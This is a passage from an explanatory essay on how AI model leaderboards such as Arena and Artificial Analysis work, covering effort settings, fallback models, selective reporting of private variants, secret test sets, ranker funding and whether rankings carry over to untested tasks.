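### The same model in several places

A statistical margin describes one entry, but a model can have several entries. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* lists five for each of the two models, one for each effort setting. Effort controls how much work a model does before it answers, and therefore how much the answer costs.

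In October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 at maximum effort, the highest in the table, and 35 at low effort. The low-effort score was just below the 36 that Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's much smaller model, got at maximum effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores differed by 29 points between its lowest and highest settings, and GPT-6.1 Sol's differed by 20. These differences are far larger than the sampling error, and asking more questions wouldn't reduce them. A company that runs Opus 5.5 at low effort learns very little from the model's first place.

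The range also depends on the tests. GPT-6.1 Sol's range was only 10 points in the previous version of the index. Other settings can matter, such as which tools a model may use, how many steps it may take and which software passes its commands to the computer.

### When a second model answers

In June 2026, testers had to decide how to score Claude Fable 5, which didn't answer every question itself. Anthropic had released it with filters that screened prompts about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Depending on how the tester had set up access, a flagged prompt either got a refusal or went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

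Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first with 64.9 points. It counted answers from Opus 4.8 as part of that result and disclosed that this fallback was used on about 8% of tasks.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Vals AI, another testing company, published results both with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and with those refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, the science exam, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the rank from 2nd to 94th, so correct answers from Opus 4.8 made up about 38 percentage points of the higher GPQA Diamond score.

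Including the fallback means the test scores the same mixture of answers that customers get when they enable the fallback. A test without the filters would measure a product that the public couldn't buy. But with the fallback included, a row named after one model contains another model's answers. Anthropic can also adjust the filters at any time, which could change the score without any change to Fable 5.

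Counting the tasks that went to a fallback model doesn't always change the order. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53% with Opus 4.8 as the fallback on 9% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 alone scored just under 46%. If Opus did as well on those tasks as on the rest, it contributed about four points, and Fable 5 would still have led with 49% without them. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, GPT-5.5 led Fable 5 by 23.8% to 22.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and by 24.0% to 22.0% on all tasks.

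Neither rule suits every reader. A biologist whose software has no fallback will get the refusals, while a programmer may hardly notice the filters. The ranker can serve both by publishing the two scores and the share of tasks that went to the second model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it again included the fallback and reported that other models had produced about 4% of the output. That figure is a share of the text, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 8%, which is a share of the tasks.

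### Putting the uncertainty in the table

A ranker can print a rank interval beside each position, as Arena does. Epoch AI publishes a lower and an upper bound for each model's score. These bounds are useful, but readers need the results on each question to test the difference between two models. Wang recommends that rankers release these results, ideally with several answers per question, so that anyone can make paired comparisons and separate the two kinds of noise.

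Tiers are easier to read than intervals, but they can mislead at the edges. In the four-entry example before Holm's correction, A and B are indistinguishable and so are B and C, yet A is clearly better than C. A line between B and C separates them without evidence, while putting all three in one tier hides A's lead over C. Statisticians often use letters instead, and two entries share a letter if the data don't show a difference between them. A would get *a*, B *ab*, C *b* and D *c*.

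Before seeing the results, the ranker should also decide how large a difference has to be to matter. Otherwise it could choose a margin that produces the winner it wants. Extra runs are most useful where entries are close and their answers vary from one attempt to the next. If the order is uncertain mainly because there are too few questions, the ranker needs to write more or leave the entries tied.

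Every row should state the effort level, tools, step limit, number of attempts, any fallback model, the date and the grader version. Showing each model at both its default and highest effort settings would help readers who never change the default, because the models may rank differently at maximum effort.

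## How developers respond to being ranked

A high rank is good advertising. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch models. By June 2026, AI developers and other companies were also paying Arena for detailed evaluations at a rate of $100 million a year, though not always just to improve their ranks.

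The honest way to climb a ranking is to build a better model, but a developer can also test many versions and publish only the highest score, which is partly luck, train the model on the kind of prompt the ranker uses, or time a release to take first place for a few days. These tactics can improve a model's rank without making it more useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

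### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a model, all with a true rating of 1,400, and Arena measures each with a standard error of 10 points. Most of the measured ratings will fall between 1,390 and 1,410, but a few will be further off by chance. The highest of the 27 will be about 1,420 on average. If the developer releases that variant and nobody sees the other scores, the model will look about 20 points better than it is, even though every measurement was fair.

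| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The first few extra variants add the most points. Going from one variant to ten adds 15 points, while going from 27 to 50 adds only about two.

A 20-point advantage means voters prefer the model 53% of the time instead of 50%, a difference few users would notice. But in the March 2026 Arena scores given earlier, 20 more points would have moved OpenAI from fourth place to second.

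For a model that wins about half its votes against opponents with well-established ratings, the standard error is roughly 347/√*n* points, where *n* is the number of votes. That is 11 points at Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes and 3.5 points at 10,000.

Real variants usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Let σ be the standard error of the measurement and τ the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings. If both follow a bell curve, the best of 27 will appear to be about 2√(σ² + τ²) points above the average variant. On average, a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck. With σ at 10 points:

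| Spread of true ratings (τ) | Apparent lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

The part of the rating that reflects real quality lasts, but the part due to luck shrinks as new votes come in. If the ranker pools 2,000 votes cast before the model was chosen with 2,000 cast afterward, about half of that luck remains in the rating. Counting only the later votes removes it entirely.

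### What Meta tested before Llama 4

The 2025 paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* investigated this practice. Shivalika Singh and colleagues, from the AI company Cohere and several universities and institutes, combined records of two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025.

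"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private variants from Meta on the main table in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the table for models that handle images. It found ten from Google on the main table and none from academic labs. Developers could withdraw any variant and leave its score unpublished.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied any favoritism. LMArena's rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any developer could submit as many as the site had room for. LMArena said it had tested nine such models for Cohere itself since January 2025. The public rules answer the charge of a secret policy, but an equal right to test still helps large companies more because they have more variants to submit.

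The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer gains. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they simulated the effect. Their paper gives two incompatible figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from 20. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena rightly objected that the simulation merely drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is several times the error in a score based on a few thousand votes, so most of the gain would come from real differences between the variants.

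In Arena's own simulation of identical models, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible given that the formula above gives 14. Arena added that the bias shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. But before the dispute, Arena listed a pre-tested model once it had 2,000 votes, including those cast during testing. The launch-day score, which developers advertise, could therefore rest entirely on the votes that led the developer to pick that variant. At 2,000 votes, the top scorer among 27 equally good variants is expected to score about 16 points too high.

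Singh and colleagues also tested the live site by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the error margins overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. The experiment matters because a developer that publishes only the higher score gains four places from that noise.

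Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real. Arena sees nothing wrong with a developer choosing the better version in such a case, because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

This defense works only if the variant that Arena's voters like best is also the best for other people and is the one the public gets. Neither condition clearly held for Llama 4. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version of Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

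Willison was also disappointed by Arena's first reply to the paper, in which Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison thought this missed the point because leaving the other scores unpublished is what lets a developer cherry-pick. Those scores would also help the public judge how reliably a company builds good models.

The evidence that developers time releases to respond to rivals is weaker. Google took first place on Arena on November 14, 2024. OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google regained it the next day with a new version. Singh and colleagues think a company could hardly top the table twice in a week unless it was testing several variants at once. They are probably right, but the dates alone can't show whether either company held a model back to respond to its rival.

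### Votes as training data

Developers that test on Arena also learn what its visitors ask, because they receive the prompts sent to models running on their own servers. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%.

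Arena called the open-source figure misleading because it left out open-weight models such as Llama, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. Adding the paper's own figures for open-source and open-weight models gives a similar share, 38.6%.

Private variants increase a developer's share of the prompts collected. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The share also depended on how often the site showed each model. On the busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

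Old prompts help predict new ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025.

To see what a developer could gain from this data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave each copy the MMLU exams.

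| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objected that Arena-Hard differs from Arena because it uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a high correlation among models not trained for the test doesn't guarantee that a model trained for it will improve equally on both. The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 200 points on the rating scale, and there is no evidence of a gain that large among human voters.

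It is also unclear whether the copies had overfitted, meaning they had learned the quirks of Arena prompts, or had become better at answering people's questions. The flat MMLU scores don't settle this, because multiple-choice exams measure neither. New prompts from people who don't use Arena would have been a better check. The experiment does show that data from Arena helps a great deal on prompts like Arena's, so developers with more of it have a real advantage.

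### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of withdrawn variants, and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. They also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had only 47. Retiring models can distort a ranking because the mix of prompts changes over time, and a retired model keeps a rating based on the old mix.

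Arena accepted some of these requests. The table compares the promises in its reply and in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as of late October 2026.

| Issue | Promise in 2025 | Rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of private variants | Say openly that every developer may test several | Several allowed, with no fixed limit |
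| Scores based on votes from before release | "Provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer tested more than ten variants at once | "Preliminary" until there are "enough" fresh votes, however many variants there were |
| Scores of withdrawn variants | None | Only the developer sees them |
| Retired models | Publish a list | Public list |
| Votes behind the table | Release all of them from July 2025 | Release "a fraction" of the data |

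The label on early scores deals with luck directly, and it now covers every pre-tested model. The label would be more useful if Arena said how many fresh votes it requires. Arena has also ruled out another form of selection by not letting developers stop the test of a public model or suppress its score once testing starts. Developers can still choose which scores to disclose for unreleased models.

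Private testing can also take up much of the volunteers' effort. The rules guarantee that at least 20% of comparisons will be between two public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. Arena used to release all the votes but now releases only a fraction, so outsiders are less able to recompute the table. People can also try to manipulate the votes, which is one reason Arena filters out unusual voting patterns.

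### Keeping the questions secret

On tests with fixed questions, the main worry is that a model was trained on the answers. Developers train models on much of the internet, so they can include a public test by accident as well as on purpose. A private test set, whose questions or answers the ranker does not publish, makes this much harder.

Private test sets and held-out answers make up 60% of the Intelligence Index in version 5, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. The lead over the best open-weight model grew at the same time, from 3 points in version 4.3 to the 12 that separated Claude Opus 5.5 from Kimi K3.1 Pro. (The developer had announced Kimi's weights but not yet released them. The best models with weights already available were 26 points behind Opus.)

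Artificial Analysis removed three tests, added two, upgraded three others and changed the weights all at once, so the change in the gap doesn't show that developers of open-weight models had trained on the public tests and lost that advantage on the private ones. One of the new tests, Terminal-Bench-Science, accounts for much of the gap. Opus scored 59% on it and Kimi 34%, and at a weight of 15% that difference is worth 3.75 index points, more than the whole gap in version 4.3. Harder tests can also separate models that scored alike on easier ones, even if nobody has seen any of the questions.

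A fair check for whether a developer has tuned a model to a test's public questions would compare its scores on public and private questions of equal difficulty. If the model did much better on the public questions and its rivals did not, that would suggest its developer may have tuned it to them. Artificial Analysis allows this comparison for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, by publishing a sample of questions that it adjusted to give results consistent with the private set.

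When it updated that test for version 5, it also removed all the questions that had been public. Models' scores fell by 2 points on average, with a median drop of 0.6. Because the update also removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, the public questions probably account for only part of this drop. Training on leaked questions doesn't seem to have inflated most models' scores on this test by much.

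When test questions are private, outsiders can't check whether a question is ambiguous, has a wrong answer or covers only a narrow part of its subject. The same update of AA-Omniscience corrected ambiguous and erroneous questions. If the test had been public, any developer who lost a point unfairly could have pointed this out. A published sample helps readers judge the kind of question, but not whether the answers to the rest are right.

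Even private tests are not completely secret. To test a closed model, the ranker usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep them for training. Private tests also don't prevent the best-of-many effect, because a developer that can submit 27 variants and see their scores can still publish the luckiest one without knowing the questions.

### Who pays the ranker

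Outsiders have to trust a ranker more when they can check less of its work. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. That September it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how Arena's users judge their models. Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks.

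Reuters reported a valuation of $1.7 billion for Arena in January 2026. On October 8 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the trade site HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) and the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026).

Arena says in its defense that it ranks all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It keeps the table free to read, publishes its ranking code and offers flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open-weight models. Its customers can check their results against samples of the votes. Arena also has a business reason to be honest, because developers would have little use for a rank that nobody believed.

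The unequal treatment that Singh and colleagues described dates from before Arena sold this service, so it isn't evidence that customers can buy a better rank. But it shows that a ranker can favor large developers without being paid to, because they have the most popular models and make the most requests.

Even if Arena treats every model equally, its paying customers may gain an advantage. A developer that pays for an analysis learns where voters prefer its rivals, and so what to work on before the next release. If Arena listed its paying customers beside the table, readers could see whether those customers tend to rise faster than other developers.

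Rankers with no stake in the outcome are hard to find. Scale AI sells data-labeling services to AI developers, and in September 2025 it launched a rival table of user votes, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Yupp, a startup that also ranked models by users' votes, shut down in March 2026 after raising $33 million. Critics have interests too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that Cohere, where many of the paper's researchers worked, had its own models on Arena.

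### What competing for rank has improved

The best evidence that competition can produce real progress is the stable order Hardt reports for the image-recognition models of the 2010s. The models that had climbed the table were mostly better at recognizing images, even though developers had spent years trying to beat each other on the same public test, which should have made overfitting very likely.

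Recent results on private questions support the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on CritPt, and memorized answers are unlikely to explain the score because Artificial Analysis keeps the physics problems private. However, the score doesn't show how much of the progress came from competition for rank rather than customer demand.

Competition has also improved the rankings. Cohere noticed that Arena was showing its model less often than its rivals' models and asked why, which a company with nothing to gain from its rank would have had less reason to do. The investigation that followed led to the label on early scores and the public list of retired models.

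How useful the competition is depends mostly on the test. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know how to raise scores, although it is expensive, and that much less is known about making a meaningful test at the frontier. FrontierCode, for instance, tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. To raise that score, a developer has to train its model to write code that maintainers would accept, which is also what many of its customers want.

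## Whether a ranking holds on tasks it did not test

Most people who consult a league table want a model for work that the table didn't test. None of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index uses a particular law firm's contracts, so the index helps that firm only if the models keep roughly the same order on them. If every model scored 20 points lower on the contracts, the best one would still be the best. The main defense of ranking is that the order can hold even when the scores change, and the strongest evidence for this comes from image recognition.

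### New photographs for old models

For most of the 2010s, researchers compared image models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They reused the same test photographs for years, so rising scores might have reflected tuning to those photographs instead of real progress. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new test photographs for ImageNet and for a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, using the original sources and labeling procedure.

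Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, which is about what the field had gained in five years, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order barely changed. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was close to

1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so a model that led another on the old photographs usually led it on the new ones too, by a slightly larger margin. AlexNet, the 2012 model that began the deep-learning era in image recognition, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

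The top model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first. But those two had been only 0.4 points apart, and with 10,000 new photographs each score had a standard error of about 0.45 points.

Tuning to the old photographs probably didn't cause the drop in scores, because the newest models lost the least even though their developers had had the most chances to tune them. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the models' scores returned almost to their original levels.

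Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried a much bigger change. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but with 1,000 entirely different categories. They chose the pictures by matching web captions to category names, with no human checking, so many labels were wrong. Then they trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on this dataset. They gave every design the same tuning budget and fixed the rules in advance to avoid nudging the results toward the order they expected.

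The nine designs had accuracies from 57% to 85% on ImageNet but only from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot. They finished in the same order on both, which would happen by chance once in 362,880 times. The relative gains also matched, with the best design about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both.

This is impressive, but the researchers retrained the designs for the new task, and people who buy a finished language model usually don't retrain it. The nine designs were also milestones from a decade of rapid progress, so most of the gaps between them were large. When Salaudeen and Hardt blurred, cropped and otherwise altered the test pictures, the top two changed places on both datasets.

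### Why language models are a harder case

Older image models had one task, and their developers trained them on the same pictures. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that language models do whatever task the prompt describes, and that their developers train them on different data, which the tester often doesn't know. A high score may therefore partly reflect better preparation for the test.

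In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried Hardt's proposal to prepare every model for a test in the same way. They tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning, a short period of extra training. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the same examples of that kind of question. The rankings from different benchmarks were much more similar after fine-tuning.

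| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau, as released | Kendall's tau, after the same training |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs of benchmarks, on average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with the other 23, on average | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics tests | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics with commonsense reasoning, on average | 0.64 | 0.72 |

A tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put 76% of the pairs of models in the same order, and 0.76 means 88%, so equal preparation halved the disagreement. When the models were tested as released, the two mathematics tests agreed less with each other than with tests of commonsense reasoning, so a benchmark's subject would have been a poor guide to choosing one, even for someone who cared only about mathematics.

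Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning creates the agreement by making the models more alike. They measured each model's perplexity, or how well it predicts ordinary text, using text from 2025 that none of the models could have seen in training. Among base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the order on the benchmarks afterward, with an average tau of 0.78, so the common order evidently existed before the extra training. The evidence is weaker for models that had already learned to follow instructions, where tau was 0.51.

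LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that uses this method, is meant for people who plan to fine-tune a model on their own data. A firm that uses a model as sold has reason to care how the developer prepared it. Training on thousands of contracts may make a model better at contracts, and equal preparation would hide that advantage. But if the developer has only trained the model on questions in the style of a popular exam, equal preparation removes an advantage that the firm would never see in its own work.

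The method is also hard to apply to the models that most tables rank. Some companies don't easily allow fine-tuning of their commercial models, and many benchmarks no longer come with training examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the need for training examples by adapting each model through reinforcement learning at test time. This brought the rankings on the same two mathematics tests closer together. Nobody has shown that equal preparation would do the same for today's leading models. The 61 models in the larger study had at most 14 billion parameters.

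### One factor behind many scores

When many tests put models in a similar order, a single underlying ability may account for much of the agreement. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability and a skill specific to that test, and the two are independent. Across a wide range of models, general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points and specific skill one of 5. The correlation between scores on any two tests is then the share of the variance that they have in common:

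20²/(20² + 5²) = 400/425 = 0.94.

Researchers use principal component analysis to look for such a factor in real scores. The first component is the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If *n* tests all have the same spread and the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component explains (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variance. For two tests with a correlation of 0.94, that is 97%.

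In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 54 benchmarks with 6,627 tasks. They ran each model under two harnesses (software that lets a model use tools and carry out commands), making 16 systems. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models have since replaced those at the top.

The first component explained 67.1% of the variance between benchmarks, which in the simple model above would correspond to a correlation of about 0.66 between any two benchmarks. The second component explained 10.1% and cleanly separated the systems that used their developer's own harness from those that used a common one. When only systems using the common harness were included, the first component's share rose to 73.7%.

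At the level of single tasks, the first component explained only 32.0% of the variance, compared with 67.1% between benchmarks. The figure is lower partly because a model may fail a task for a reason unrelated to any other task, and averaging across a benchmark reduces the effect of such failures. But benchmarks also appear to measure abilities specific to them. If everything outside the common factor were peculiar to one task, averaging 100 tasks would cancel nearly all of it, and the first component would explain about 98% of the variance between benchmarks.

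Shi and colleagues also hid half of each system's benchmark scores and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was 6.3 points, compared with 11.7 for guessing the benchmark's average. The error was 0.4 points for HumanEvalFix, which tests code repair, and 20.2 for FinanceAgent, which tests research on company filings. Other benchmarks would therefore be much less useful for choosing a model for financial research than for choosing one to repair code.

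So a strong common factor is a good reason to expect a much better model to be better at most new tasks too. It also lets people who build rankings leave out redundant tests. In this study, the researchers picked 12 benchmarks for their independence, and every other benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with at least one of them.

However, the factor is of little use for comparing models that are close together. After adjusting for harness and benchmark difficulty, Shi and colleagues estimated that the best and worst models were 45 points apart, but Gemini 3.1 Pro led second-placed Claude Opus 4.6 by only 5.6. The best and worst harnesses were 8.7 points apart, so the choice of harness could matter more than the choice between those two models.

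A common factor also doesn't prove a single cause. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the first component rose with the amount of computation used to train each model. More computation may improve many separate skills at once, which would produce the same statistical pattern as one general ability.

### Where the order held and where it changed

The models in the image studies had one task. Three studies of language models tested how far a ranking holds across programming languages, subjects and kinds of office work.

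In *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) removed logging statements from 63,965 pieces of code in six programming languages and had seven models put them back. Programmers add these statements so that a running program records what it is doing. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second in all six languages, while models in the middle and at the bottom changed places. Spearman's rho between the rankings for two languages averaged 0.912, which for seven models is equivalent to about two or three swaps between neighbors.

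In this setting, a C++ programmer could have found the two best models from the Java results. Zhong and colleagues also tested the models on 744 cases in which developers had added a logging statement to existing code, giving the models only the code from before the change. On this task, which is closer to what a programmer would want a model to do, the same two models no longer held the top two places in every language. Some of the change may be noise, since there were only about 124 cases per language. Still, the ranking changed less between programming languages than it did when the task became more realistic.

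Programming language sometimes matters more. In the LeetCode speed tests described earlier, a quarter of model pairs switched order between one language and another.

The subject of the questions can matter as much. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) describes BenchHub, which collects questions from 54 existing benchmarks and labels each question by subject. The researchers ranked 15 open-weight models separately in six broad subject areas, such as science, technology, and art and sports. The typical model's best and worst ranks were five places apart. Of the 105 pairs of models, 29.5% switched order from science to art and sports, a tau of about 0.41.

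Some of the difference between a model's best and worst ranks is also noise, because each ranking used only part of the questions and any random error widens that difference. But models with similar overall accuracy did have real differences by subject. Among pairs whose overall accuracy was within five points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, while the median was 4.70 points when each pair's gaps were averaged across subjects.

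The BenchHub researchers then built test sets for particular uses. For an English legal chatbot, they chose law questions that required reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-Next-80B came first and Qwen3-30B second on a general test set, but the two swapped places on the legal set. A single swap between neighbors is weak evidence that the smaller model is better at law, but it does show that a firm couldn't rely on the general ranking to choose between them. Four of the top five models were the same on both sets, so the general ranking was much more useful for making a shortlist.

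*MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, covers a still wider range of requirements. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) used it to evaluate 39 models on ten German-language datasets. They tested summarization, question answering and topic extraction, and also assessed hallucination, energy use, political values, and how open providers were about how they built their models. No model was best on every criterion, and different models led on different tasks.

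A general-ability factor gives no reason to expect a ranking by test scores to carry over to criteria that aren't abilities. A more capable model doesn't necessarily use less energy, and its developer may publish nothing about its training data.

Dalerci and colleagues also found that model size alone predicted quality poorly. This need not conflict with the link between training computation and general ability, because developers can train models of the same size for very different lengths of time and on data of different quality. The researchers report that public institutions in Germany often choose a model because of media coverage or its country of origin. Even a ranking that carries over imperfectly to other tasks could be a better basis for choosing.

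### How far a lead carries over

The earlier example of general ability and specific skill can show why the leaders change places so easily. Among the wide range of models, general ability had a standard deviation of 20 points. Among the leaders alone it might be only 3, because they are all very good. If specific skill still has a standard deviation of 5, the correlation between two tests falls from 0.94 to

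3²/(3² + 5²) = 9/34 = 0.26.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the same two tests put about 89% of pairs in the same order across the wide range of models, but only 59% among the leaders, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

The size of the lead matters as well. In this invented example, the chance that the model ahead on one test is also ahead on another is:

| Lead on the first test | Any two models from the wide range | Two leaders |
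|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 58% | 53% |
| 10 points | 83% | 63% |
| 20 points | 97% | 75% |

A lead of a given size is weaker evidence that a model will do better on other tasks when both models are near the top of the table. The top models hardly differ in general ability, so most of any gap between them comes from skill at that particular test.

If the test and the new task share 20 of the 25 units of variance in specific skill, the correlation among the leaders rises from 0.26 to (9 + 20)/34, or 0.85. A close match between the test and the work is therefore most valuable when the candidates are about equally strong, because almost any reasonable test will correctly order models that are far apart.

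Real cases broadly fit this pattern. The order of the image models held best where the gaps between them were large, and the FinTrace models, which differed widely in strength, barely changed rank when the weights changed. In Arena votes, by contrast, one of the top models overall ranked last for one family of languages.

This makes a high correlation between two tables easy to misread. Suppose two tests rank three leading models in opposite orders, giving a rho of −1. If the ranker adds seven weaker models that both tests place below the leaders in the same order, rho rises to 0.95, although a buyer choosing among the three leaders would still get opposite rankings from the two tests. Zhang and colleagues included models from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold range, so even their tau of 0.76 may overstate how well one benchmark would order the strongest few.

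Rankers who cite a high correlation as evidence that a table holds on other tasks should report the correlation separately for the top models. That figure will be uncertain with only five or ten models, so they should also publish how often each pair of top models changes order from one test to another.

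## Choosing a model with the help of a ranking

A buyer can use a league table to help cut hundreds of models down to a few without adopting the table's order. The buyer first excludes models that fail a fixed requirement, then drops the ones that others dominate, takes a shortlist from the table, and tests the shortlist on its own work.

### Narrowing the field

Fixed requirements, such as a maximum response time or a rule about where data may go, often exclude the top-ranked model. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort the highest score among 74 comparable models. It was also the most expensive, at $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index, and the second slowest, at 44 minutes per task against a median of 13. It took nearly four minutes to start its answer, so a company choosing a model for live customer chat would have to exclude it, at least at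 that setting.

A hospital that can't let patient data leave its own servers can use only models with downloadable weights. The best of these scored 32 on the index in October, and the order of the commercial models above it doesn't help the hospital choose. Artificial Analysis notes that the index mainly tests English text, so a buyer who needs a model for Polish text or image analysis should start with another ranking.

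Different requirements favor different models. In a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, Claude Opus 5 scored highest on intelligence, Mercury 2 wrote fastest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started answering soonest, and Llama 4 Scout could take in the most text at once. No model was among the leaders on more than one of these measures.

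Buyers can easily exclude too many models at this stage. A buyer who would accept a five-second wait in return for much better answers prefers speed but doesn't require a four-second limit, so shouldn't reject a model for missing it.

A buyer has to apply its exclusions before it removes dominated models. In early November, according to Artificial Analysis, Meta's Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5's 36 points at a third of the cost per task, so it dominates Haiku on score and cost. A company whose rules forbid buying from Meta would lose a good candidate if it dropped Haiku as dominated and only then excluded Muse Ember.

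A buyer can easily drop a model that scores lower than another and costs more. In October, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 scored no more than 55 at $13.04 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04. When two models have close scores, the buyer should keep both, because a small lead in the table is weak evidence that the same model will lead on other tasks. For the same reason, the shortlist should include any model whose rank interval reaches the top few places.

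The buyer then collects tasks from its own work, runs every shortlisted model on each task and has someone mark the results without knowing which model produced them. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Optima* describes a tool that automates much of this. It builds a test from the buyer's files or records of earlier AI work, runs it on leading models and reports cost and time per task alongside the scores.

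### What an extra point costs

To estimate cost per task, Artificial Analysis adds up what a model's input and output cost on each test, divides by the number of tasks and weights the tests as in the index. This is a better guide than the price list because some models use far more tokens than others to do the same task. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, a fifth less than OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra, but Fable 5.2 costs about four times as much per task.

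On October 27, 2026 the three highest-scoring models in Artificial Analysis' table were these, all at maximum effort:

| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 | $2.49 more than Sol |
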